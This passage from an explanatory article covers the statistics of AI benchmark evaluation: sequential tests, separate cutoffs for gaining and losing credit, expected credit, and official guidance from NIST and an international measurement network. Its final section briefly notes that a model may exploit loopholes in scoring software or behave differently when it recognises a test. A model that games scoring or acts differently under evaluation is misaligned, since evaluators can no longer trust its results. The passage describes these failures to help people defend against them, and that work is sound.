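4. If the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, the system fails.
5. Otherwise the evaluator gives it another item.

The running total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answers would be at 86% accuracy and at 85%. After 400 items, Model B's 344 right answers give a total of 0.16 and Model A's 336 give −0.49, so both tests continue. On average, Model A's test would end after about 1,300 items and Model B's after about 4,800. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would need about 360 items, and one at 70% would need about 125.

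The saving is smallest when the true accuracy is about 85.5%, where the average test takes roughly 5,400 items and some run past 7,700. Evaluators therefore need a maximum length, after which they can record the result as undetermined. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), for example, uses Wald's test to decide when several language models have debated a question long enough, and labels the answer "best-effort" if neither boundary has been reached by the last round. The standard test assumes that successive results are independent. If an ability test began with its easiest items, a weak system could pass before it reached the hard ones.

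Evaluators can't get the same benefit by checking an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every batch and stopping at the first pass, because this is a milder form of retrying until a system passes. For a system exactly at the cutoff, checking after each of two equal batches raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to about 8%, and checking after each of five raises it to about 13%.

### Separate cutoffs for gaining and losing credit

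If evaluators test a system repeatedly, they can require stronger evidence to change its rating than to keep it. In the running example, a system would gain the two points at 352 or more correct answers and lose them at 328 or fewer. Any score in between would leave its rating unchanged.

With new items each time, each model's rating would change on about 3% of retests in the long run, instead of 42% for Model B and 40% for Model A. Model B would hold the points about 90% of the time and Model A about 9%.

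The disadvantage is that the rating depends on the system's history. Two systems with the same true accuracy and the same latest score can have different credit because one did well a year ago. If Model A got the points by luck, it would keep them for six or seven retests on average. The rule is therefore better suited to a hospital that monitors one system than to a table that compares many. The designers would also have to decide whether a new version of a model inherits the old version's points.

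### Expected credit

Expected credit is the allotment multiplied by an estimated pass probability. The simplest estimate treats the observed accuracy as the true accuracy. Observed accuracies of 84% and 86% then earn 0.55 and 1.40 points, which is what Models A and B average under the step in the long run.

OIML uses a closely related quantity, the conformance probability, which is the chance that an item really meets the requirement, given its measurement. If the evaluator considers every true accuracy equally likely before the test, the conformance probabilities are 0.27 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B, so each model gets almost the same credit as before.

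This credit function is an S-curve. With 2,000 items, the same accuracies would earn about 0.2 and 1.8 points. The curve approaches a single step as the evidence improves, which makes sense if the cutoff marks a real difference in what a system can be trusted to do.

Near the cutoff, expected credit varies less than step credit, but it still varies widely. For a system with a true accuracy of exactly 85%, expected credit is spread almost evenly between 0 and 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 1.00 for the step. A longer test doesn't reduce this variation. For six such abilities, the standard deviation of the total is 1.4 points with expected credit and 2.4 with the step. Readers can also mistake 1.40 points for 70% of an ability, when it means roughly a 70% chance of meeting the standard for the whole ability. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer would still have to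 choose a cutoff for the probability.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST hopes better reports will help organisations decide which AI systems to buy and use.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which followed in February, recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) or generalized accuracy (on new questions as well). Treating each question's score as one observation gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. With data from 22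 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. A narrower interval would let evaluators use a smaller guard band with the same questions.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, released *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running several trials per item, and using a power analysis like the one above to choose the number of items. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for comparing an interval with a cutoff.

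The network also wants evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another. It suggests starting with 20–30% of the items reserved for the final test, though it notes that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. This protects against choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test, but the smaller final test makes results near a cutoff less certain. With 100 of the 400 items left, the 95% bound rises to about 91%, and Model B would pass less than one time in ten.

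### Errors that these methods miss

All of these methods deal with chance. OIML assumes that the people taking a measurement have already corrected for any significant systematic error they know about, which AI evaluators often can't do. Suppose Model A has memorised the answers to 15% of the items and gets 84% of the rest right, for an average of 86.4%. With the 95% bound, it would wrongly pass the 400-item test about 20% of the time and a 7,700-item test about 97% of the time, because the longer test measures the inflated accuracy more precisely.

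Secret questions are a better defence against memorisation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with large models that process both images and text. Secret questions can still have wrong answer keys or measure an ability other than the one named.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists other errors that adding items won't fix. A model may find a loophole in the scoring software, or behave differently because it recognises a test. A poor prompt or a faulty server can make it look weaker than it is. The network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and to compare early scores with published ones. To set a guard band wide enough to cover all these errors, evaluators would have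 to guess how large the errors are.

These methods also don't show whether 85% was the right standard, and most of them don't capture progress far from the cutoff.
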